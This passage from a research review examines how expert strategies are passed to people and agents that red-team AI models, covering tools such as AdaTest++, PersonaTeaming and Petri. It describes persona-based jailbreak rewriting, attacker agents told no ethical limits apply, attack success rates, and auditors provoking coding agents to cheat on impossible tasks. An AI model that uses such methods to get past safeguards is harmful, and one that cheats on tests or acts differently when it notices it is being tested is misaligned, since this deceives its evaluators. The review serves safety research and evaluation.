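| A list of the kinds of test that a subject allows | To list controversial topics |

The templates preserve the form of the experts' requests but not the knowledge behind them. An expert who has read about negation knows to ask for sentences with "not" in them, but the template leaves the subject blank and gives a novice no help in choosing one.

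### Six practitioners use the templates

Six employees of a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers, then tried AdaTest++. All had used language models before, and five had professional experience with machine learning. After a ten-minute video and a short practice session, each worked for 30 minutes. Three looked for bias in a commercial sentiment classifier, starting from 13 ready-made topics such as age and religion. The other three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3.

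The practitioners found an average of 0.83 failures per minute. The templates directly generated 37% of the failures in both tasks. The practitioners also created 27 topics of their own, of which only two overlapped.

The useful templates differed between the tasks. For the classifier, the first two templates in the table generated all of the failures that Rastogi and colleagues attribute to templates. For the bot, most of these failures came from filling gaps. One practitioner used a gap to request proof of claims, some true and some false. Asked to prove that the earth is round, the bot replied that there was no scientific proof.

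Some practitioners had trouble fitting their hunches into the templates, and they rated the templates as less useful than the tool's other new features. One who was looking for religious bias felt there was "a goldmine in here somewhere" but couldn't phrase the request. The practitioners used the templates more in the second half of the session, so some of the difficulty may have come from unfamiliarity.

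### Whether the experts' strategies caused the success

No group used AdaTest++ without the templates, so the study can't show how many failures the templates added. The 37% figure includes any failures that people found with a template but would have found without one. AdaTest++ had a box for free-form requests, which the experts had used to make the requests that inspired the templates. A practitioner without the templates could have typed similar requests there.

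The rate of 0.83 failures per minute doesn't suggest a large benefit from the templates either. Rastogi and colleagues report that people found between 0.6 and 2 failures per minute in studies of the original AdaTest, which had no templates. But those studies gave people a narrower topic and some tests to start from, so the templates may have helped more than this comparison suggests.

The small overlap between topics is weak evidence that people explored widely, because only three people did each task and the two tasks were very different. The models are also obsolete, and some of the bot's failures were on simple arithmetic that current models get right.

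More basically, nobody tested whether the six experts were better than other people at finding failures. The everyday users in DeVos and colleagues' study also started from what they already knew, and Cabrera and colleagues' data scientists also formed hypotheses from surprising outputs. Most people may already use these two strategies when they have a reason to look for failures, in which case a novice would gain little from learning them.

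### A list of what to test

There is better evidence for a simpler aid, a list of things to test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), the paper that introduced CheckList, reports an experiment in which 18 people tested a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. All had some experience with language software, but only one was familiar with this task. Six worked without help. Another six received short descriptions of abilities that a language model should have, such as understanding negation and the order of events. The last six received the same descriptions and a tool that made many test cases from one sentence with blanks.

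| | No help | List | List and gap-filling tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list more than doubled the number of bugs people found. The gap-filling tool greatly increased the number of cases but added only 0.7 bugs, which could easily be chance with six people per group. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, but someone who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

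People without the list mostly tested vocabulary, synonyms and typos. They presumably knew what negation was but didn't think to test it. Knowing to test it is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, and a short written reminder seems to have been enough to pass it on. The AdaTest++ templates leave out this kind of knowledge.

The list can help experienced testers too. Microsoft's sentiment analysis team, which already tested its model extensively, spent about five hours using CheckList and found many bugs it hadn't known about. The team also thought of abilities to test that weren't on the list, such as handling texts of different lengths.

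A list of what to test can come from a language model instead of an expert. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) describes Weaver, a tool that uses a language model to generate a map of concepts related to the task and recommends a varied selection to the tester. Its designers worried that testers tend to explore only concepts close to the ones they started with. If a model can write a good list, researchers should compare experts' lists with the model's before using scarce interview time on them.

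### Inexperienced auditors with a library of strategies

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments with inexperienced people. In it, 71 students, most of whom had never done any red teaming, tried to find failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI assistants, and about half used the assistants first.

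One assistant suggested messages based on a library of about a dozen strategies, such as building a false claim about a product into a question or making the same request on behalf of different kinds of customers. It named the strategy behind each suggestion and gave a reason for it. A second assistant flagged possible failures, and the third drafted a report.

With the assistants, the students' average attack success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average number of strategies each student tried rose from 2.5 to 3.3. Every strategy was used by at least one student without the assistants, but only 10 students used a typical strategy, compared with about 21 with the assistants. The library therefore spread strategies that a few students would have thought of anyway. However, 35 of the 71 students had no successes in either condition.

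The messages students wrote themselves also succeeded more often when the assistants were available (12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% when they weren't). Students may have learned from the suggestions. One said that after some practice "it was a lot easier to come up with my own prompts."

However, the students decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and the assistant that flagged failures may have changed their standards. They rated 43% of the chatbot's replies as high or critical in severity with the assistants and 14% without them. Better attacks may explain some of this gap. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition each came from, which would separate the effect of better attacks from that of looser judgement.

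The experiment also lacked a group that received suggestions from the same language model without the library, so its results don't show whether the strategies helped or whether any suggestions would have worked as well. The strategies came from published research, not from watching experts, though practitioners helped decide which parts of an audit the assistants should do.

Twenty-four students said the suggestions helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, but six said the suggestions narrowed their thinking. One of the six noticed that they were writing prompts "that followed a similar style" after using a few from the assistant. Such imitation may also be why the success rate of self-written messages rose. Novices improve by copying good examples, but if everyone on a team copies the same ones, they may end up with the same blind spots.

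A library of strategies also goes out of date. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI in online shopping. The practitioners wanted to know when the strategies were last updated and whether they reflected current attacks. One described the job as managing "the red teaming agents" rather than doing the red teaming.

### Wider searches with fewer recorded findings

Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2025) began *Vipera* by studying how five people with auditing experience examined AI-generated images. Auditors usually just looked at the pictures. One was more systematic and generated about 30 images for each of ten occupations, from janitor to CEO, then compared the people in them.

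Their tool, Vipera, makes such comparisons easier. If someone has generated pictures of a doctor, Vipera may suggest trying a nurse, and it then shows how the two sets differ, for example in gender. It also displays a tree diagram of what the pictures contain. In early tests, auditors said a diagram like this worked as a checklist.

Twenty students and four expert auditors then used Vipera and two simpler versions of it for 15 minutes each. When they had AI suggestions, they tried more prompts and checked more features of the images, but they bookmarked fewer findings per prompt, with an average of 0.8 in the full version compared with 1.2 in the simplest.

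Everyone used the simplest version first and the full version last, so they may have been running out of new things to find by the end. They may also have bookmarked less because they were busy exploring. Even so, a tool that widens a search doesn't necessarily produce more findings, and a study that reports only how many strategies or topics people tried could overstate the tool's value.

Experts and students drew on much the same sources of insight, including the pictures themselves, comparisons between prompts and personal experience. The study doesn't support the idea that experts search images in a special way that a tool could copy, though with only four experts it could easily have missed a difference.

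### Personas

A tool can also give testers a character to imitate. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used personas, which are written descriptions of imaginary people with a background, habits and aims. It tried these personas first in automated attacks and then with human red teamers.

The automated experiment started with RainbowPlus, an existing program that rewrites harmful requests to fit chosen categories of risk and styles of attack. Deng and colleagues added a persona to the rewriting instructions. They wrote four personas, two of adversaries and two of everyday users, and also had a language model generate new ones to suit each request. They tested all the versions on six models from the GPT, Qwen and Gemini families. The diversity score is higher when the rewritten prompts share fewer words.

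| Persona | Average attack success rate | Average diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated adversaries | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated everyday users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The adversaries succeeded more often than the everyday users. Deng and colleagues think a persona's motives and goals raise the success rate, while details such as age and occupation mainly add variety. This is plausible, but the two kinds of persona also differed in skills, and two handwritten examples of each are too few to separate the causes. GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged the results, so systematic errors in its judging could have favoured some personas.

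The user study involved 11 industry practitioners who evaluate or red team AI systems. They rewrote prompts by hand for about ten minutes, used risk categories and attack styles for another ten, and then spent about 30 minutes writing personas and editing the prompts the tool produced from those personas.

People who edited more of these prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), and people who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One practitioner wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote the most personas, made only three edits and never succeeded. Deng and colleagues conclude that continuing to revise a prompt seems more productive than writing another persona.

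This is sensible advice, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. Each edit gives a person another chance to succeed, so successes would rise with edits even if later edits were no better than the first. Writing personas also leaves less time for editing, and people may have written new ones because their attacks were failing. It would be fairer to randomly assign people to either revise one persona's prompts or write several personas, and give everyone the same number of attempts.

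Several practitioners valued the tool's suggestions even when they didn't follow them, because they helped them stop repeating themselves. Ten of the 11 wrote a persona based on themselves, but they were more reluctant to pursue harmful content when writing in the first person. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." A fictional character might therefore protect testers from some of the distress that Kim and colleagues found when people provoked insults about their own group.

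However, a fictional character may be a poor guide to how real people behave. One practitioner thought most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. Another wanted the tool to work out what a journalist would be trying to achieve instead of just rewording the request. Researchers could learn this by interviewing journalists or experienced red teamers and writing personas from their answers. The personas in this study came from the researchers, the participants and a language model, so the study doesn't test whether a persona can pass on an expert's strategy.

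### Judgements that templates leave to the tester

The tools mostly help people decide where to look for failures, but a tester also has to notice surprises, judge what counts as harm and decide when to stop.

The practitioners who used AdaTest++ had trouble deciding when they had enough evidence for a hypothesis to move on. One also requested sentences biased against Mormons but did not test unbiased sentences about them, and so could not tell whether the mere mention of Mormons affected the classifier.

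A template could include a calculation that helps testers decide when to stop testing a topic. Suppose the refund chatbot gives a wrong answer to 10% of questions about gifts. A tester who asks ten randomly chosen gift questions has a 35% chance of seeing no errors (0.9¹⁰). With 29 questions, that chance falls below 5%. The tester would still have to decide whether checking for a 10% error rate on gifts matters more than testing an unexplored topic.

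It is harder to design a template that helps people notice failures they weren't looking for. One AdaTest++ user was looking for one kind of failure when the bot answered a question by repeating it. The user recognised this as a different failure and created a new topic for it. A template can make such discoveries more likely by giving people more outputs to read, but it can't tell them to look for a failure its author never imagined. It can even distract them from one. An expert who used Vipera said that starting with the AI guidance would have meant missing insights that came from simply examining the images.

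The clearest evidence about judging harm comes from Ribeiro and Lundberg's non-experts, half progressive and half conservative, who looked for acceptable political comments that a moderation system wrongly flagged as toxic. They wrote comments for their own side and also role-played the other. Six other people then judged whether they could imagine posting the comments themselves. They approved comments twice as often when the writer was on their side as when the writer was role-playing. AdaTest helped people find failures much faster, but it didn't teach them what the other side would consider appropriate.

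If a tool makes this judgement for people, they may accept it. In Park and colleagues' experiment, an AI assistant flagged 275 of 310 replies as failures. Students chose the same category of failure as the assistant for 96% of these and the same severity for 81%. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changes. They didn't accept everything, since they counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful, but the reports mostly contained the assistant's opinions and are therefore better evidence of its judgement than of the students'.

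Worked examples might pass on more of an expert's judgement than a blank template. According to Park and colleagues, the system for everyday auditors presented in *WeAudit* (2025) includes worked examples and lets people see and discuss one another's explorations. A useful example for a novice from the refund tester would include the correct date, the odd word "received", the tests the tester rejected and the reason for stopping. The practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted similarly detailed records, but they wanted them to repeat an attack after developers had tried to fix the problem.

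## Expert strategies in automated attack and audit generation

An automated tester chooses its own tests, often thousands in one run, whereas tools for human testers leave the final choice of each test to a person. An expert can therefore influence an automated tester only through what they wrote or recorded beforehand.

### From a person's strategy to an automated tester

Written instructions are the most direct way to give an agent an expert's strategy. The refund tester could tell an agent to compare customers who took their purchases home on different days, and explain why. Instructions can convey the goal and any reasons the expert can state, but not the cues the expert uses without noticing. In a 2026 study of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues found that people often tell an agent to act as an expert but say little about what such an expert would do. The AdaTest++ templates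 and PersonaTeaming's personas are more detailed instructions.

A worked example shows a complete test, including details the expert might not think to mention, but the agent has to figure out which details mattered. From the kettle example alone, it might conclude that the chatbot has trouble with kettles. Examples can also show the agent how to judge results. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigating agent sample findings marked as good or bad, and "The model is biased" was one of the bad ones.

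A library of named strategies, such as the one Inie and colleagues compiled, records the range of things experts try, but usually not their sense of when to try each one. An agent using the library therefore needs another way to choose, such as looking at its results so far. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system that adapted its tests to earlier results found more failures than a fixed set of tests, for every target where the two could be compared.

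Developers can also train an attacking model on records of human sessions. The model may pick up habits that the experts never put into words, but the records leave out the tests they considered and rejected. If developers train only on the successful attempts, they also lose much of what was recorded. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed challenge logs in which only about 2% of attempts succeeded. A trained model is also harder to correct than written instructions. If the shop changes its refund policy, the tester can edit an instruction in a minute, but nobody can easily find an outdated habit inside a model.

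Given a seed instruction, the agent decides how to conduct the conversation. The instruction captures the expert's idea of what could go wrong, but usually little of how the expert would look for it.

### Instructions for people and for agents

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They identified 13 ways in which the instructions or the surrounding exercise varied, including length, the breadth of the risk, the use of examples, definitions of harm, time limits and payment. Instructions for agents ranged from a single line to more than 500 words.

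The instructions for people were usually long, often concerned a particular subject, and often set limits, such as a ban on destructive actions. Agents were often told that no legal or ethical limits applied, probably because the attacking model might otherwise refuse.

Examples for people could contrast valid findings with invalid ones, which helps a tester judge results. Examples for agents were rarer and mostly showed a successful attack to imitate. An agent given only successes, like a red teamer who saves only successes, has no failures to compare them with.

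The review covers only what organisations published. Some withheld their instructions to prevent misuse, and people at in-person events may have received advice that nobody wrote down.

### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues tested whether such differences matter by taking the instructions from five exercises with human testers. Anthropic and Meta had written theirs for crowdworkers. The other three came from a study of security professionals, a public competition, and Kim and colleagues' study of people who had attended universities outside Seoul.

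A language model rewrote each of the five for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For autonomy, the broad version described the harm in general terms, the intermediate version named the misuse of intellectual property, and the specific version added the example of reproducing a long passage from a particular novel.

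A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set, and an existing program refined them. The researchers tried the attacks on five open-weight models, making 22,500 attempts in total. After technical failures, 20,812 responses remained, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged which were harmful.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad risk | 18.3% |
| Intermediate risk | 16.1% |
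| Very specific risk | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

Instructions with examples had a success rate 7.3 percentage points (about 50%) higher than those without. Instructions with definitions of harm had a success rate 3.6 points lower than those without. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition may trigger a safety refusal.

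On average, attacks succeeded more often for broad and very specific risks than for intermediate ones, but the advantage of very specific risks came entirely from psychological harm. For psychological harm, the success rate fell from 20.7% for broad risks to 16.0% for intermediate ones, then rose to 22.7% for very specific ones. For autonomy and physical harm, it fell with each increase in specificity. The researchers used only one topic at each level for each kind of harm, so they can't separate the effect of specificity from the effect of the topic. The models may have guarded some topics better than others.

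The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the 20,812 responses might suggest, because it comes from only five original documents. Two contained examples and two contained definitions, and the competition's instructions contained both. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the documents could explain the results.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with examples and 15.1% with definitions. Both averages include the competition's instructions, so the gap must come from the other document in each pair, which was Anthropic's for examples and Meta's for definitions. If each document produced about the same number of attacks, Anthropic's succeeded about 13 points more often than Meta's. But Meta had also told its testers to avoid clearly offensive words and to keep messages to 30 words. If the rewritten versions kept these rules, the rules could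 have weakened the attacks, and the definitions may have done no harm.

Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with an unnamed proprietary frontier model. It succeeded more often than the small model as an attacker and was harder to attack as a target. The main patterns reappeared, but with the stronger attacker, the evidence that examples and definitions mattered was much weaker unless the analysis ignored other differences between the five documents. The replication is reassuring because most of the original targets were small and one dates from 2023.

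The researchers also compared the influence of instructions with that of the target model. Among the five open models, a typical change of target shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm shifted them by 1.24. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the choice of model. This is true of those five models, which were about equally easy to attack. With the frontier model added, targets varied much more, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 5.7 for a change of target.

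### Wording and strategy

Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisations publish their instructions along with their attack success rates. This seems sensible, because the instructions may be part of the reason an exercise finds little harm of a certain kind.

But the experiment doesn't show whether an expert's strategy helps. The five documents mainly told people what to look for and what rules to follow. Kim and colleagues had also given their participants cards with suggested strategies. The adapted instructions still told the attacker to consult these hints, but contained only a placeholder in place of the cards.

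The researchers also didn't compare experts' instructions with novices'. They named the harm in advance and measured how often the attacker provoked a harmful response, so the attacker had little chance to discover a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. A strategy for testing the refund chatbot could be excellent even if the chatbot passes most of the tests it suggests, as long as one reveals a new error.

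Anyone who compares expert and novice strategies will have to control for how they are worded. If the expert's advice includes examples and the novice's doesn't, the expert's may do better just because of the examples.

### How Petri uses a seed instruction

In one of Petri's seeds, quoted in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor model plays a user who doesn't realise they are near the start of a manic episode, and tries to get the target to support irrational or destructive plans.

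From this short paragraph, the auditor model invents a user and writes the target's system prompt (the background instructions a developer gives a chatbot). It then talks with the target for up to 30 turns by default, simulating the results of any software tools the target uses. If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as sycophancy and cites the messages behind each score. The tool has 38 built-in dimensions, and users of the tool can add their own.

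The manic-episode seed is based on the insight that a chatbot's agreeableness could be dangerous to a manic user. The seed doesn't describe how such a person talks or which plans they might propose, so the auditor has to supply both. A psychiatrist might have added that the user has hardly slept for days and feels wonderful, and that the first plan should sound like an ordinary business idea. The auditor might generate these details without help, in which case the psychiatrist's version would add little.

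Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported that the current version, Petri 3.0, was released in May 2026. According to Anthropic, users can now adjust the auditor and the target separately. An add-on called Dish tests a model with its real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it, so the model is less likely to realise it is being tested. Petri also now works with Bloom, a tool for studying a single behaviour in depth.

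Meridian Labs' *Skills* describes how users can give the auditor, in addition to a seed, folders of instructions and files to open during an audit. One suggested use is a playbook for testing a particular behaviour, with phases, tactics and things to watch for. The playbook would be a natural place to record what an expert says in a critical decision interview, such as the refund tester's heuristic about answers that word a rule differently from the policy.

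The two detailed examples on the page instead contain realistic material: an email archive and a customer-service application. The auditor decides whether to open a folder by reading a short description of it. Some of Sheshadri and colleagues' agents never tried a tool that was available to them, so the auditor might also never open a good playbook.

### How much the author of a seed matters

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives some evidence that writing seeds carefully matters. When a seed was vague, the auditor often filled the gaps with implausible details. The developers rewrote seeds by hand, adding background and specific names and making opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. They also built a classifier that prompted the auditor to rewrite unrealistic messages.

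On Claude models, rewriting the seeds produced a median relative reduction of 21.7% in how often the target said it was in a test. The classifier, an automatic check, produced a 37.2% reduction on its own and a 47.3% reduction when combined with rewriting.

With more realistic seeds, several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when the developers read the conversations, they found that some targets had missed the subtler opportunities. A lower score could therefore mean either that the target behaved well or that it did not notice the opportunity. Someone has to read the conversations to tell which, and the developers recommend doing so whenever a seed is revised.

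These tests used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, as auditors. A more capable auditor might fill the gaps in a vague seed more convincingly, which would make the seed writer's skill less important.

Slater and colleagues gave additional material to newer auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. In one experiment, the auditor tried to make a coding agent cheat on impossible programming tasks. It could read the abstract of a paper describing a related benchmark and records of the target's behavior on that benchmark. The average cheating score rose for all four combinations of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10.

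The researchers then removed the records and kept the abstract, and most of the effect remained. A paragraph by people who had thought about how to provoke cheating was evidently more useful than many examples of the target's behaviour. But the examples did not show an expert at work, so recordings of expert testers might still be more helpful.

The benefit was also narrow. It disappeared when Slater and colleagues described the same kind of cheating differently, and the extra material had no consistent effect on sycophancy or on obeying harmful instructions. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration reduced the cheating score in both combinations where the score had been high enough to fall, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Material that makes a test more realistic can therefore make the test less effective at provoking a failure.

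When results are this sensitive, it is risky to judge a strategy from one version of a seed. In one experiment, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) added a rephrased version of each of its 12 seeds to make its results depend less on the exact wording. A study of seed authors' skill could also rephrase each seed, and have experts and novices write seeds about the same concerns. None of the Petri studies described here compared experts with novices in this way.

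### Practitioners' experience packaged for agents

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report by a team from Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University, describes a commercial platform that turns practitioners' interviews and work records into material for AI agents. The platform's design draws on the critical decision method. For each case, it records the context, the cues, the judgement, the action, the limits on what the practitioner may do, and the outcome. It then converts these records into rules, warnings, exceptions and step-by-step procedures.

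The team tested the platform with material from 20 randomly selected users in fields such as accounting, healthcare and flood response. The listed fields did not include AI red teaming. An agent answered 177 questions in three ways, and a language model scored the answers out of 100.

| What the agent could use | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No practitioner material | 70.63 | 16 seconds |
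| The original records | 79.75 | 34 seconds |
| The platform's rules and procedures | 89.58 | 57 seconds |

One question was whether a traffic accident counted as a workplace injury when the worker had made a detour to pick up a child. The agent distinguished the mediator's role from the official decision about the injury when it had the platform's material, but had not clearly done so without help.

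The agents in the second and third rows drew on the same sources, so comparing them suggests that organising an expert's records can help as much as having them. But the company was testing its own product, and the scorer may have preferred longer or more structured answers. Such a preference could explain why the platform's agent beat both alternatives on 176 of the 177 questions. That agent also took more time, so some of the gain may have come from extra work.

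It is unclear how much of the material was the practitioners' own knowledge. The platform produced 167 rules, procedures and other items from two interview files supplied by the injury mediator. In the available review records, people had finished checking only nine candidate items, and 331 were still waiting. The language model may have added a good deal of general knowledge. The team could have tested this by asking the same model to write rules and procedures without any practitioner's records.

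### People and automation on the same challenges

If agents already search better than people, there is less reason to copy people's strategies. Mulla and colleagues compared agents with people using logs from Crucible, a website where the security company Dreadnode hosts challenges to defeat AI systems. The logs cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges.

Each case was one user's work on one challenge. People solved 69.5% of the cases in which they used any automation and 47.6% of those in which they worked entirely by hand. Among the cases with automation, they solved 76.9% of the 160 that were purely automated and 63.1% of the 187 that also involved manual work. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were faster.

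The gap doesn't show how much automation helped, because users chose their own methods. People who can write a program to attack a chatbot probably know more about security and may be more determined. The researchers also had to infer the method from the logs, and they initially labelled every session with ten or fewer messages as manual, so someone who sent three messages out of curiosity and left would have counted as a manual failure. But people may have turned to automation only when a challenge was hard, which would make automation look less effective than it is.

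Another difficulty is that human skill and effort vary widely. The median user made 18 attempts, the most active made 37,698, and 41% never solved a challenge. Average human performance is therefore a poor guide to what an expert would do, and a company choosing between an agent and its best red teamer needs to know how that red teamer performs.

Costs are also hard to compare, because a program can make thousands of cheap attempts while a person makes a few expensive ones. Suppose a tester who earns $60 an hour needs 20 two-minute attempts to find each failure, which costs $40. The same tester takes three hours to write a program that needs 1,000 one-cent attempts to find each failure. The first failure found with the program costs $190 and each later one costs $10, so the program's total cost is lower from the seventh failure onward. A comparison would therefore favour the person if each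 were limited to 20 attempts, but the program if each were limited to $1,000.

The Crucible logs also end in March 2025, well before the current generation of models. At that time, automation often meant that a person decided what to try and wrote a program to try it many times, so the automated cases also reflect human strategy. Today's agents can do both themselves. In Shenoy and colleagues' more recent auditing game, Claude Fable 5.1 identified flaws more often than the human auditors did. However, that task involved reading research records, so the result doesn't show whether humans or models would find more failures in a chatbot.

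### The experiment still missing

None of these studies shows whether an expert's strategy makes an agent better at finding failures. A direct test would compare three versions of the same agent: one given strategies elicited from experts, one that writes its own strategies before starting, and one that starts without either. All three would have the same model, target, tools and budget.

The second condition is essential because any plan might help, even one that doesn't come from experts. In Cho and colleagues' tutoring study, newer models did about as well with rules they wrote themselves as with rules drawn from experts' conversations.

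The researchers would have to keep the answers out of the experts' advice. An expert who has already tested the refund chatbot might tell the agent to ask about late deliveries. The researchers would do better to interview experts about other systems, then check their accounts against session logs. An editor could put the experts' strategies and the agent's own into the same format, with the same length and number of examples. The agent should also get as much time to prepare its strategies as its budget allows, or the experts' advantage might only reflect more preparation.

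The score should be the number of new, distinct failures. If an agent makes the refund chatbot give the wrong deadline for gifts in 50 slightly different ways, that should count as one failure. Before the experiment, the researchers would list the failures they already knew about. Afterwards, people who didn't know which condition produced each result would judge whether the failure was real, whether it was new, and whether it recurred in a fresh conversation. The researchers could also plant unpublished flaws in some targets to show what all three conditions missed.

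The experiment would need many runs because agents' results vary. If the number of new failures per run has a standard deviation of 3 and the experts' strategies add an average of 2, the researchers would need about 36 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If all 36 runs used one expert's advice, the researchers would learn only whether that expert's advice helps. They would learn more about experts in general from three runs with each of 12 experts' advice, although they might need more runs if the experts differed a lot.

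It would also help to record where each test came from. Zhang and colleagues label their tests by whether the system repeated an existing test, adapted one or invented its own. With similar labels, researchers could see whether an agent used the expert's advice, ignored it or improved on it. If the agent never opened the advice, researchers could learn little about the strategy from a poor result.

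The researchers should compare which failures each condition found, as well as how many. Suppose the experts' strategies and the agent's own each lead to ten new failures, but only four are the same. Judging by the averages, the experts would seem to have added nothing, yet using both sets of strategies would reveal 16 failures instead of ten. To check that the gain didn't come just from a second run, the researchers would compare this total with the total from two runs of the agent using only its own strategies.

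A fourth condition, with strategies from novices, would show whether expertise matters or whether any person's ideas add variety. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with new models, because agents may be able to think of the experts' strategies themselves within a year.
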